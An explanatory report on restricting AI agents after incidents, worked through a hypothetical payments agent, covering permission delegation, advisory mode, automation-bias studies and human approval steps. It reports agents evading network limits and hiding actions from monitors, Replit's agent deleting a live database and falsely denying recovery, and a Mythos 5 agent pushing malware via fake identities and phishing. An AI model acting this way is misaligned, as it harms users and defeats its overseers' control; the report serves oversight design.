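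Other agents may have inherited the permission. If the payments agent passes foreign invoices to a helper agent and gives it a copy of the bank credential, restricting the first agent doesn't affect the second. In Tallam's design, an agent's authority is the overlap of everything held along the chain of delegation:

**helper's permissions = (manager's) ∩ (payments agent's) ∩ (helper's own)**

The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it appears in every set and has not expired. If the company removes payments to new accounts from the middle set, the helper loses that permission at its next check. This works only if every payment passes through a checkpoint, because a helper with a copied credential can use it directly at the bank and bypass the check.

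Tools can also do more than their names suggest. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disabled internet access for some tasks but still let the agents use an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents began exchanging messages through it. The payments agent may have a similar gap if it can still update supplier records. It could change a supplier's account number and then pay the new account under that supplier's name. If half of the $16,000 in losses returned that way, the daily loss would be $12,000 instead of $4,000. The company could prevent this by making its software treat a changed account number as a new account.

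An agent may look for such gaps because it has lost a tool. In the September incident, the OpenAI model was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Diario TI reports that its permitted search tool gave no useful results, so it tried to reach search engines directly, failed, and then found another way to contact an outside chatbot. An agent can behave like this without malice, just by persisting at a task that its remaining tools make difficult.

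Finally, a restriction may be present in the settings but have no effect. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects and found 162 security-related combinations of settings that the software accepted without warning about their joint effect. In 94 of these cases, the combination switched off a security control, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). In one project, a server meant to require a valid certificate would accept any client, and the conflicting options had existed for 21 years. The study covered general software, but permission systems for agents also rely on settings that can conflict. After removing a permission, the company should submit a harmless request that ought to fail and confirm that it does.

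### OpenAI's restrictions from July to October 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is a large, well-documented case of a company taking tools away from AI agents. It involved models running on OpenAI's research computers for research and training, not a service for customers. The people who lost the use of these models were mainly OpenAI's own researchers.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
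|---|---|
| July, immediately after the attack | Paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| Soon afterwards | Restored a more limited and secure way to execute code |
| The following weeks | Reviewed the paused workloads one by one; some resumed and others needed changes first |
| By 18 August | Had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
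| September, after the incident of the 20th | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and other work in which they used tools |
| 1 October | Resumed frontier training without live internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the July and August steps, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms the October date.

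OpenAI made the July restriction broad, then restored work piece by piece, as in the more demanding search in the payments example. This was sensible because agents had just attacked outside companies and OpenAI didn't yet know what else they could reach. It was also slow. In mid-August, many workloads involving the forthcoming Astra model were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environment first.

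OpenAI acted quickly once it had recognised the attack, but its time to effect, counted from the first warning signs, was much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission a month earlier. When other signs appeared, on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

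After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then set AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. Business Standard reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. A connection meant only for metrics can still carry other traffic. OpenAI has since patched software, tightened network restrictions and told the vendors what it found.

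OpenAI also says, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), that its test agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding the activity from its monitors. That is reassuring if the monitors work, but in an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

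Cutting off internet access doesn't completely isolate a model. OpenAI still needs some outside connections for monitoring and testing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that physically disconnecting the data centres would require research teams to work at sites around the world. He doubted the extra security would justify the cost.

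OpenAI kept much of the useful work going by providing a substitute for the live internet. Its models can still use browsers and coding tools, but only in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" but hasn't said what those safeguards would be. The restriction was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

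These events show that a company can accept considerable losses to restrict tools its own staff depend on. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, though it gave no figures. The events are weaker evidence about restricting tools that customers use, because OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that its research settings differ from those in which customers use released models. Replit, a coding platform, is a closer comparison. After an accident in 2025, it separated its agent's test database from customers' live data.

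A customer's agent may also need a live internet connection. A model can practise booking flights on stored web pages, but a traveller needs today's seats and prices. Removing internet access would be close to a shutdown for that traveller, even though the agent could still read, write and plan as well as before.

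## Advisory mode: the system recommends and people act

In advisory mode, an operator removes all of an agent's permissions to act but still lets it read documents and write recommendations for a person to carry out. The payments agent would still match invoices to orders and propose paying $4,200 to a certain account, but a clerk would have to log in to the bank and send the money.

Under an approval step, the system still carries out the action itself. For example, an agent might prepare a payment, wait for a clerk's consent, and then send the money. It therefore needs a working bank credential, which it could misuse if the approval software failed. An agent in advisory mode has no such credential.

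### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role the user plays. An operator can change an agent's level of autonomy without changing the model.

| Level | User's role | Payments agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and leads the work | A clerk works through the invoices and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | The clerk pays foreign suppliers while the agent pays domestic ones |
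| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance when the agent asks | The agent asks which late invoices matter most |
| 4 | Approver: signs off important actions and removes obstacles | The agent asks before it sends any large payment |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and can press an off switch | The agent pays everything |

Advisory mode is closest to level 1, and approval is closest to level 4. Advisory mode matches level 1 only loosely, because a level 1 agent may carry out its own suggestion once the user accepts it, which advisory mode does not allow.

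In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an older ten-level scale for automation in general. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 4, and approval is level 5.

The two modes are therefore next to each other on the older scale but three levels apart on the newer one. The older scale describes who chooses and carries out a single action, while Feng and colleagues consider how involved the user is in the whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Advisory mode gives the last stage back to a person and can leave the first three to the machine.

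### When the clerk only copies

Suppose the agent displays a complete payment order every few seconds, and a clerk types each one into the bank's website without looking at the invoice. This still meets the definition of advisory mode because a person carries out the action, even though nobody has judged whether the payment is right.

Herrmann puts people who carry out an AI's decision without question in the same group as conventional software. In his example of a system that reorders stock, whether a clerk or a computer places the order, a human decision-maker must first be able to review it and change its timing or quantity.

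The time spent on each payment roughly indicates whether anyone is reviewing it. In an eight-hour day, a clerk who processes 100 payments by hand has 288 seconds for each, and one who processes 200 on the agent's advice has 144. To clear all 20,000 requests, each of the company's thirty staff would have to process 667, at 43 seconds apiece. That may be enough time to type a payment but hardly enough to check it. A growing backlog would pressure staff to work at that pace, and a manager who watched only the queue would think the restriction was going well. If staff stopped checking the agent's recommendations, its 0.2% error rate would again result in forty wrong payments a day.

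Having clerks copy the agent's recommendations still limits it somewhat. It can't act at night when the staff are home, faster than thirty people can type, or in ways that no clerk sees. The effect is roughly that of a rate limit combined with a cancelled credential. If a clerk writes a script that pastes the recommendations into the bank's website, these limits disappear and the agent runs unsupervised under the clerk's name.

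The company can measure how much judgement its staff are adding. It could mix fifty recommendations it knows are wrong into a month's work, arrange for the bank to block any that the clerks approve, and count how many they reject. If they reject only five, they are catching about a tenth of errors like those in the test.

### Replit's deleted database

The July 2025 accident at Replit shows what advisory mode can and can't prevent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

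Lemkin's instruction failed because the agent still had working access to the database. In advisory mode it could have recommended the deletion, but Lemkin would have had to run the command himself.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. This was false, and he recovered the database with Replit's rollback function. Advisory mode would not have prevented this second error, because the error was itself advice. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could restore in minutes.

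Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on X. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, had changed the agent to consult Replit's documentation, and was working on a mode for planning and chat only. Replit later released this as Plan mode. Masad also pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from a backup.

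Plan mode is an advisory mode that the user switches on. The agent discusses the work and breaks it into steps without changing the code. Once the user switches to building, the agent can act again and Plan mode offers no protection against an accident. The separate databases provide protection at that stage while letting the agent keep working. Masad's post is the company's own account and gives no figures on how often its agent had damaged live data.

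### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of error that result. People commit errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a clerk pays a forged invoice that the payments agent recommended paying. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when the agent fails to mention that the company already paid an invoice last week and the clerk doesn't check. Most of the experiments below measure only errors of commission.

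The rates in these experiments vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports some of the highest, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
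|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The payments clerks would see errors much less often than these radiologists did. At an error rate of 0.2%, a clerk who handles 200 recommendations a day would see a wrong one about every two and a half days. The clerk would therefore get little practice at catching errors and have many reasons to trust the agent.

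Other studies found much lower rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 estimates made with AI support, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. In 29 cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38, about 7% of all the estimates, they abandoned a correct answer. Under time pressure, they didn't do this more often, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7% probably understates the danger, because it is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right.

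Part of the difference may arise because the cadets, the public and the tumour experts all gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the radiologists worked with the AI's suggestion in view. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding first among the measures that reduce over-reliance in people.

The West Point study also found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This could easily happen when an agent is moved to advisory mode after an incident, because the staff know it has made mistakes. In the first weeks, they may catch more of its errors but also reject many good recommendations.

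### Advice from language models

Advice from a language model usually comes with a fluent explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) predicts that this will make it more credible than older automated advice. Doctors who know about the risk of trusting it too much are still vulnerable. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician summarises the results. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

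Less experienced people may benefit most from an AI system's advice and also be the most likely to accept it when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

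The effort needed to correct a recommendation also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An advisory screen that fills in the whole payment order, and makes the clerk retype it to change anything, would encourage clerks to leave errors uncorrected.

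*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychology students learn which advisers to distrust. Each student answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, the model argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The first two experiments also had a group whose adviser was right half the time. The researchers then measured how often students accepted the model's answer to the fifth question, on which it always disagreed with them.

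| Experiment and type of advice | Students learned the right answer after each question | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

In the first two experiments, the students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time. In the third experiment, the students had answered the question correctly with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

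Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The students trusted it from the beginning and lost that trust only when someone showed them it was wrong. Their ratings afterwards suggest some had noticed the bad adviser's errors, but this didn't change what they did.

The setting was artificial. The students had nothing at stake, the conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, and the model was instructed to deceive. The finding about feedback is still useful for an operator. The payments clerks may not hear about a wrong payment for weeks, and the complaint may go to another department. If the company reports each discovered error to the clerk who acted on the advice, that clerk has a chance to adjust.

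The third experiment also suggests keeping recommendations short. Students accepted wrong answers after 42% of conversations but only 17% of one-line hints. A clerk needs evidence to check a payment, but showing the supplier's record beside the invoice may work better than a paragraph of argument. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

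### Recommending an action or only analysing the facts

An operator can also choose how much of the thinking to leave to the agent. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see how people are affected when machines take over more of a task. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages of the work or did more within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But people were less aware of what was going on, and they performed worse when the automation failed.

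The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Advisory mode usually carries this higher risk, because the agent tells the clerk what to do. In a stricter form, the agent would only supply analysis. It might report that the invoice matches an order for $2,400 and that the supplier changed its bank details on Tuesday, and leave the clerk to decide whether to pay. This would be slower, so the company would clear fewer than 6,000 requests a day.

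This result may not carry over fully to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from such experiments, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off as a guide to design, with some changes to the model. All of this work predates language models. For the payments company, the experiments justify a trial of analysis-only advice, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors it would prevent.

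### Persuasion by argument

A system in advisory mode can still do harm by persuading people to act harmfully. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive current models are. In the first, people discussed a question of British policy with an AI or a human and rated their agreement before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the last experiment, the AI raised donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

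The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can say in a short time. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, compared with 54 words and 95 seconds for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered little, since people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

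Workplace advice resembles this in that it arrives as text, often in quantity, and the reader can't verify every claim. But a clerk can check the advice against an invoice and an order, while an opinion on policy has no such document to check against. The people in the study were also talking to a stranger with little at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A payments agent normally has no such instruction, although a forged invoice could contain one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about politics, but it doesn't help with payments because the money leaves the bank within minutes.

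The study is therefore good evidence that an AI could persuade a doubtful clerk to make a bad payment, though only weak evidence that this happens in routine work. Capping the length of recommendations would be an easy precaution, but the researchers limited length and speed together, so it isn't clear that a limit on length alone would be enough.

### Thirty staff acting on advice

The payments company's thirty staff can each carry out 200 payments a day on the agent's advice, or 6,000 in total. The other 14,000 requests are late, which costs $28,000 a day. The total loss also depends on how many of the agent's errors the staff catch. If they follow every recommendation, 12 of the 6,000 payments are wrong, which costs another $6,000.

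| Agent's error rate | Leave it alone | Advisory, no errors caught | Advisory, half caught | Advisory, all caught | Shutdown, staff work by hand without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $34,000 | $31,000 | $28,000 | $34,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $58,000 | $43,000 | $28,000 | $34,000 |

At the present error rate, advisory mode costs more than leaving the faulty agent alone, even if the clerks catch every error. At an error rate of 1%, advisory mode is much cheaper than doing nothing, but it is cheaper than a shutdown only if the clerks catch more than 80% of the errors. The company therefore depends more on its clerks' judgement as the agent gets worse.

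Carrying out all 20,000 payments on the agent's advice would take 100 people, which is half the number needed by hand but more than three times the number of staff the company has left. At the 0.2% error rate, advisory mode costs less than leaving the agent alone if the company has more than 50 staff and they catch every error, or more than about 67 and they catch half. If they catch none, it never saves money, because 100 people copying the agent's advice would make the same 40 mistakes a day as the agent did, and the company would also have to pay their wages.

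Advisory mode therefore needs the staff and skill that the company lost by letting the agent act alone, and it may not restore the skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the AI tool only gave advice, but the doctors' unaided detection rate still fell after its introduction.

Advisory mode costs much less if the company applies it only where most of the harm occurs. In the earlier example, payments to new accounts make up 2,000 requests a day and cause $16,000 of the $20,000 in losses. Twenty staff could decide these by hand before seeing the agent's recommendation, and the other ten could look into disagreements. If the staff are wrong 0.5% of the time and the agent 1.6%, and they make different mistakes, there would be about 42 disagreements a day. If the ten resolved them all correctly, nearly all the harm from new accounts would disappear. However, the staff and the agent could still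 make the same mistake, for example when a good forgery fools both.

Advice from the agent can also lead to more mistakes than having no agent. Working alone, the staff make ten mistakes a day on new accounts, while the agent makes 32. Even if the reviewers accept every correct answer from the agent, they will make more mistakes than the staff did alone if they also accept more than ten of its 32 wrong answers, or 31%. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students without feedback gave up a confident, correct answer after 38% to 48% of conversations, but after only 16% to 19% of one-line hints. Clerks with an invoice in front of them may do better than students with a physics puzzle, but the company would be wise to show its reviewers the agent's answer without letting the agent argue for it.

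## Restoring human approval steps

An approval step takes less staff time than advisory mode because the agent still carries out the action once a person has consented. A payments clerk can review 400 proposed payments a day but can make only 200 on the agent's advice. Some agents come with approval steps that users later switch off. An operator can often restore these by changing a setting, but it is harder to find people who will read what they approve.

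### When the person decides

| Form | When a person decides | Payments agent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each action | Before every action | A clerk approves each payment | Hundreds of similar decisions a day |
| Consent to a plan | Once, before the work starts | A manager approves a list of 600 invoices to pay | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Escalation on a warning sign | Only when something looks wrong | A clerk sees payments to suppliers whose bank details have just changed | Errors without a warning sign go through |
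| Review afterwards | After the action | A clerk checks yesterday's payments | The money may be gone |

Reviewing actions afterwards can replace an approval step if mistakes are easy to reverse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which software checks risky actions instead of the user. The agent may edit files inside the user's project without any check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. A bank transfer is much harder to undo, unless a compulsory delay gives a clerk time to cancel it.

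Consent to a plan works only if the plan is specific. If a manager approves "pay the overdue invoices", it isn't clear whether that covers an invoice that falls due at noon or one payable to a new account. Software can enforce a list of invoice numbers, accounts and maximum amounts, but it can't reliably enforce what the manager intended. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested its automatic check. In most of the failures it examined, the check identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

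### Where the check must sit

Like the checkpoint that enforces tool permissions, the approval check has to sit outside the model, between its request and the tool. An instruction to ask first is not enough, as the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database at Replit showed. For the payments agent, a sound arrangement would have four steps:

1. The agent asks the approval software to make a payment. The agent has no bank credential of its own.
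2. The software shows a clerk the account, the amount and the invoice, taken from the request and the company's records and not from the agent's summary.
3. The clerk decides, and the software records the decision in a log that the agent can't edit.
4. If the clerk consents, the software uses its own credential to send exactly the payment that the clerk saw.

If the agent had the credential, it could pay without asking. It could also make a payment the clerk had not approved if it were able to change the payment after the third step.

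Anthropic's automatic check has a similar position. Before a command runs, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check is supposed to examine what the script does. A second check applies when the agent delegates work to a helper agent, because the helper would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's.

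Standing permissions can make even a well-placed check ineffective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

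An operator that restores approval steps therefore also has to find and cancel the standing permissions. Otherwise, the system may rarely request approval even with the approval step switched on. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions while running, although Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these broad permissions is incomplete.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. That change removed approval steps, but the evidence is just as relevant to an operator considering restoring them.

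The main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired by Anthropic through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

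The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
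| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone, because the testers caught only about 5% of the commands it missed.

They also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. As with automation bias, people who see a long run of harmless requests come to expect another.

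The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product that makes its long-running agents more attractive. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which suited the classifier because it is designed to block destructive and irreversible ones. The study also covers only one kind of work, in which the prompts interrupt people who are trying to do something else. A clerk whose whole job is to check payments might do much better. If researchers with no product to sell repeated the experiment with developers working on their own code, the results would be more informative about ordinary use.

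Outside organisations tested the classifier but not the human reviewers. Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks off, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of this result. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

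### Rejected prompts and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of Claude Code's single permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many users click without reading. They may, but the figure alone is weak evidence of it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 were dangerous.

The 39% rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because a developer may reject a plan for being slow, ugly or not what she had in mind, as well as for being dangerous. Still, people who reject that many plans are evidently reading them. A plan arrives when the user is already thinking about the task, and it gives her more to disagree with than a prompt to run one command, which may be one of dozens that afternoon. Neither figure measures the share of dangerous plans that people catch, which is what an operator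 would most like to know.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so people working on riskier systems may have kept manual approval for that reason.

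In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running in an automated process with nobody to ask, the software ends the process.

These thresholds make ordinary false alarms unlikely to trigger the fallback. In Anthropic's tests, the complete classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, a session would reach twenty false blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and the chance of any three consecutive harmless actions all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, a false alarm often repeats because the agent tries something similar again. Still, a person prompted after three blocks has a reason to be suspicious, unlike someone who has just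 approved fifty harmless commands. Anthropic gives no figures on how well people decide when prompted after repeated blocks.

### The malicious pull request in July 2026

In July 2026, people stopped a dangerous action by an AI agent during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately allowed them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

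In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, a network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. It mistakenly believed this would help it solve the challenge. Anyone can propose a change to such a project through a "pull request", but only its maintainers can accept it. A pull request is therefore an approval step, though the maintainer had not introduced it in response to an AI agent.

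AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but a computer science student gave the first warning. Sinan Can Demir was looking for projects to contribute to when he saw the pull request and publicly warned that it contained malware, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026). The agent denied this, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to agree that the code was clean. Demir began to doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in a sandbox, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons.

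Demir had much more information and time than Anthropic's testers, and he had chosen to examine the change. He could read all of it, run it in isolation and get a second opinion. The timeline from AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours. A tester saw one command, in someone else's project, after a series of harmless ones. The maintainer also had the code, but by the time he rejected the code he had Demir's warning, and nobody knows what he would have done without it.

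This is only one case, so it can't provide a catch rate to compare with the 13.6%. But AISI's security monitoring detected the agent's activity separately, so our knowledge of the case doesn't depend on somebody having caught the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Running the code briefly gave the agent access to the tester's sandbox, according to the diagram that Willison reproduces. On an ordinary computer, the same check could have done real damage.

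The agent couldn't accept its own pull request, so it tried to influence the people who could. It emailed them under false names, sometimes with malicious downloads, to obtain credentials that would let it accept the change itself. It also left a message for other AI agents claiming that the pull request already had approval. An approval system should therefore count only decisions from people whose identity it has verified, and store those decisions where an agent can't forge them.

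*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists warned after the incident against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers are independent. Lena Brandt looked like a second reviewer but was one of the agent's fake identities, and the agent timed her comment to seem unplanned.

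### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon's online store had suffered several outages, one of which led to more than 22,000 complaints on Downdetector. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced the rule in an email, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

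In a public statement, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document for the meeting about the outages. According to Fortune (2026), the first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, relaying a report by Business Insider, describes a programme of "controlled friction", planned to last 90 days, for changes to about 335 of Amazon's most important systems. Both accounts could be accurate if Amazon tightened the rules for all changes to those systems, not just AI-assisted ones, but that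 is a guess.

A related measure is better established. Amazon confirmed that it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an interruption at its cloud division in December 2025. The press had linked the interruption to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the interruption had little effect on customers.

The best-known example of a large company restoring human approval may not have happened as the press described, and none of these accounts includes figures on whether the added review reduced outages. The case still illustrates two difficulties. The first is workload. NDTV notes that AI has let Amazon's engineers produce more code, which has caused problems for the traditional review process. If each engineer proposes twice as many changes, the senior engineers have to spend twice as long reviewing or half as long on each change.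 The second is that review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the AI tool doesn't, and a senior engineer who checked the wrong advice against the same outdated wiki would have approved it.

### What review costs

An often-quoted estimate from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. The model's text processing accounts for another 20% to 25%. McKinsey presents the oversight estimate as a general observation about customer-service tasks in banking, not as data from one bank, and doesn't explain how it arrived at the numbers.

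McKinsey expects people to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs in a different banking process, opening accounts for new customers. Combining the two estimates would be risky, but a hypothetical can show why reviewing everything is expensive. Suppose an agent costs $100 to run over a given period, including $70 for oversight, and people review a fifth of its work. If they reviewed all of it, oversight would cost $350 and the total would rise to $380.

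Whether that is too much depends on what the work cost before. In McKinsey's illustration of account opening, the total cost per customer, including oversight, falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. A bank that saves this much might be able to afford several times as much review, at least for a few weeks after an incident.

Approval also delays work, especially for an agent left running overnight. Anthropic says that among Claude Code's business users, those who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Again, users chose the mode themselves, and the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

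### Thirty reviewers and 12,000 payments

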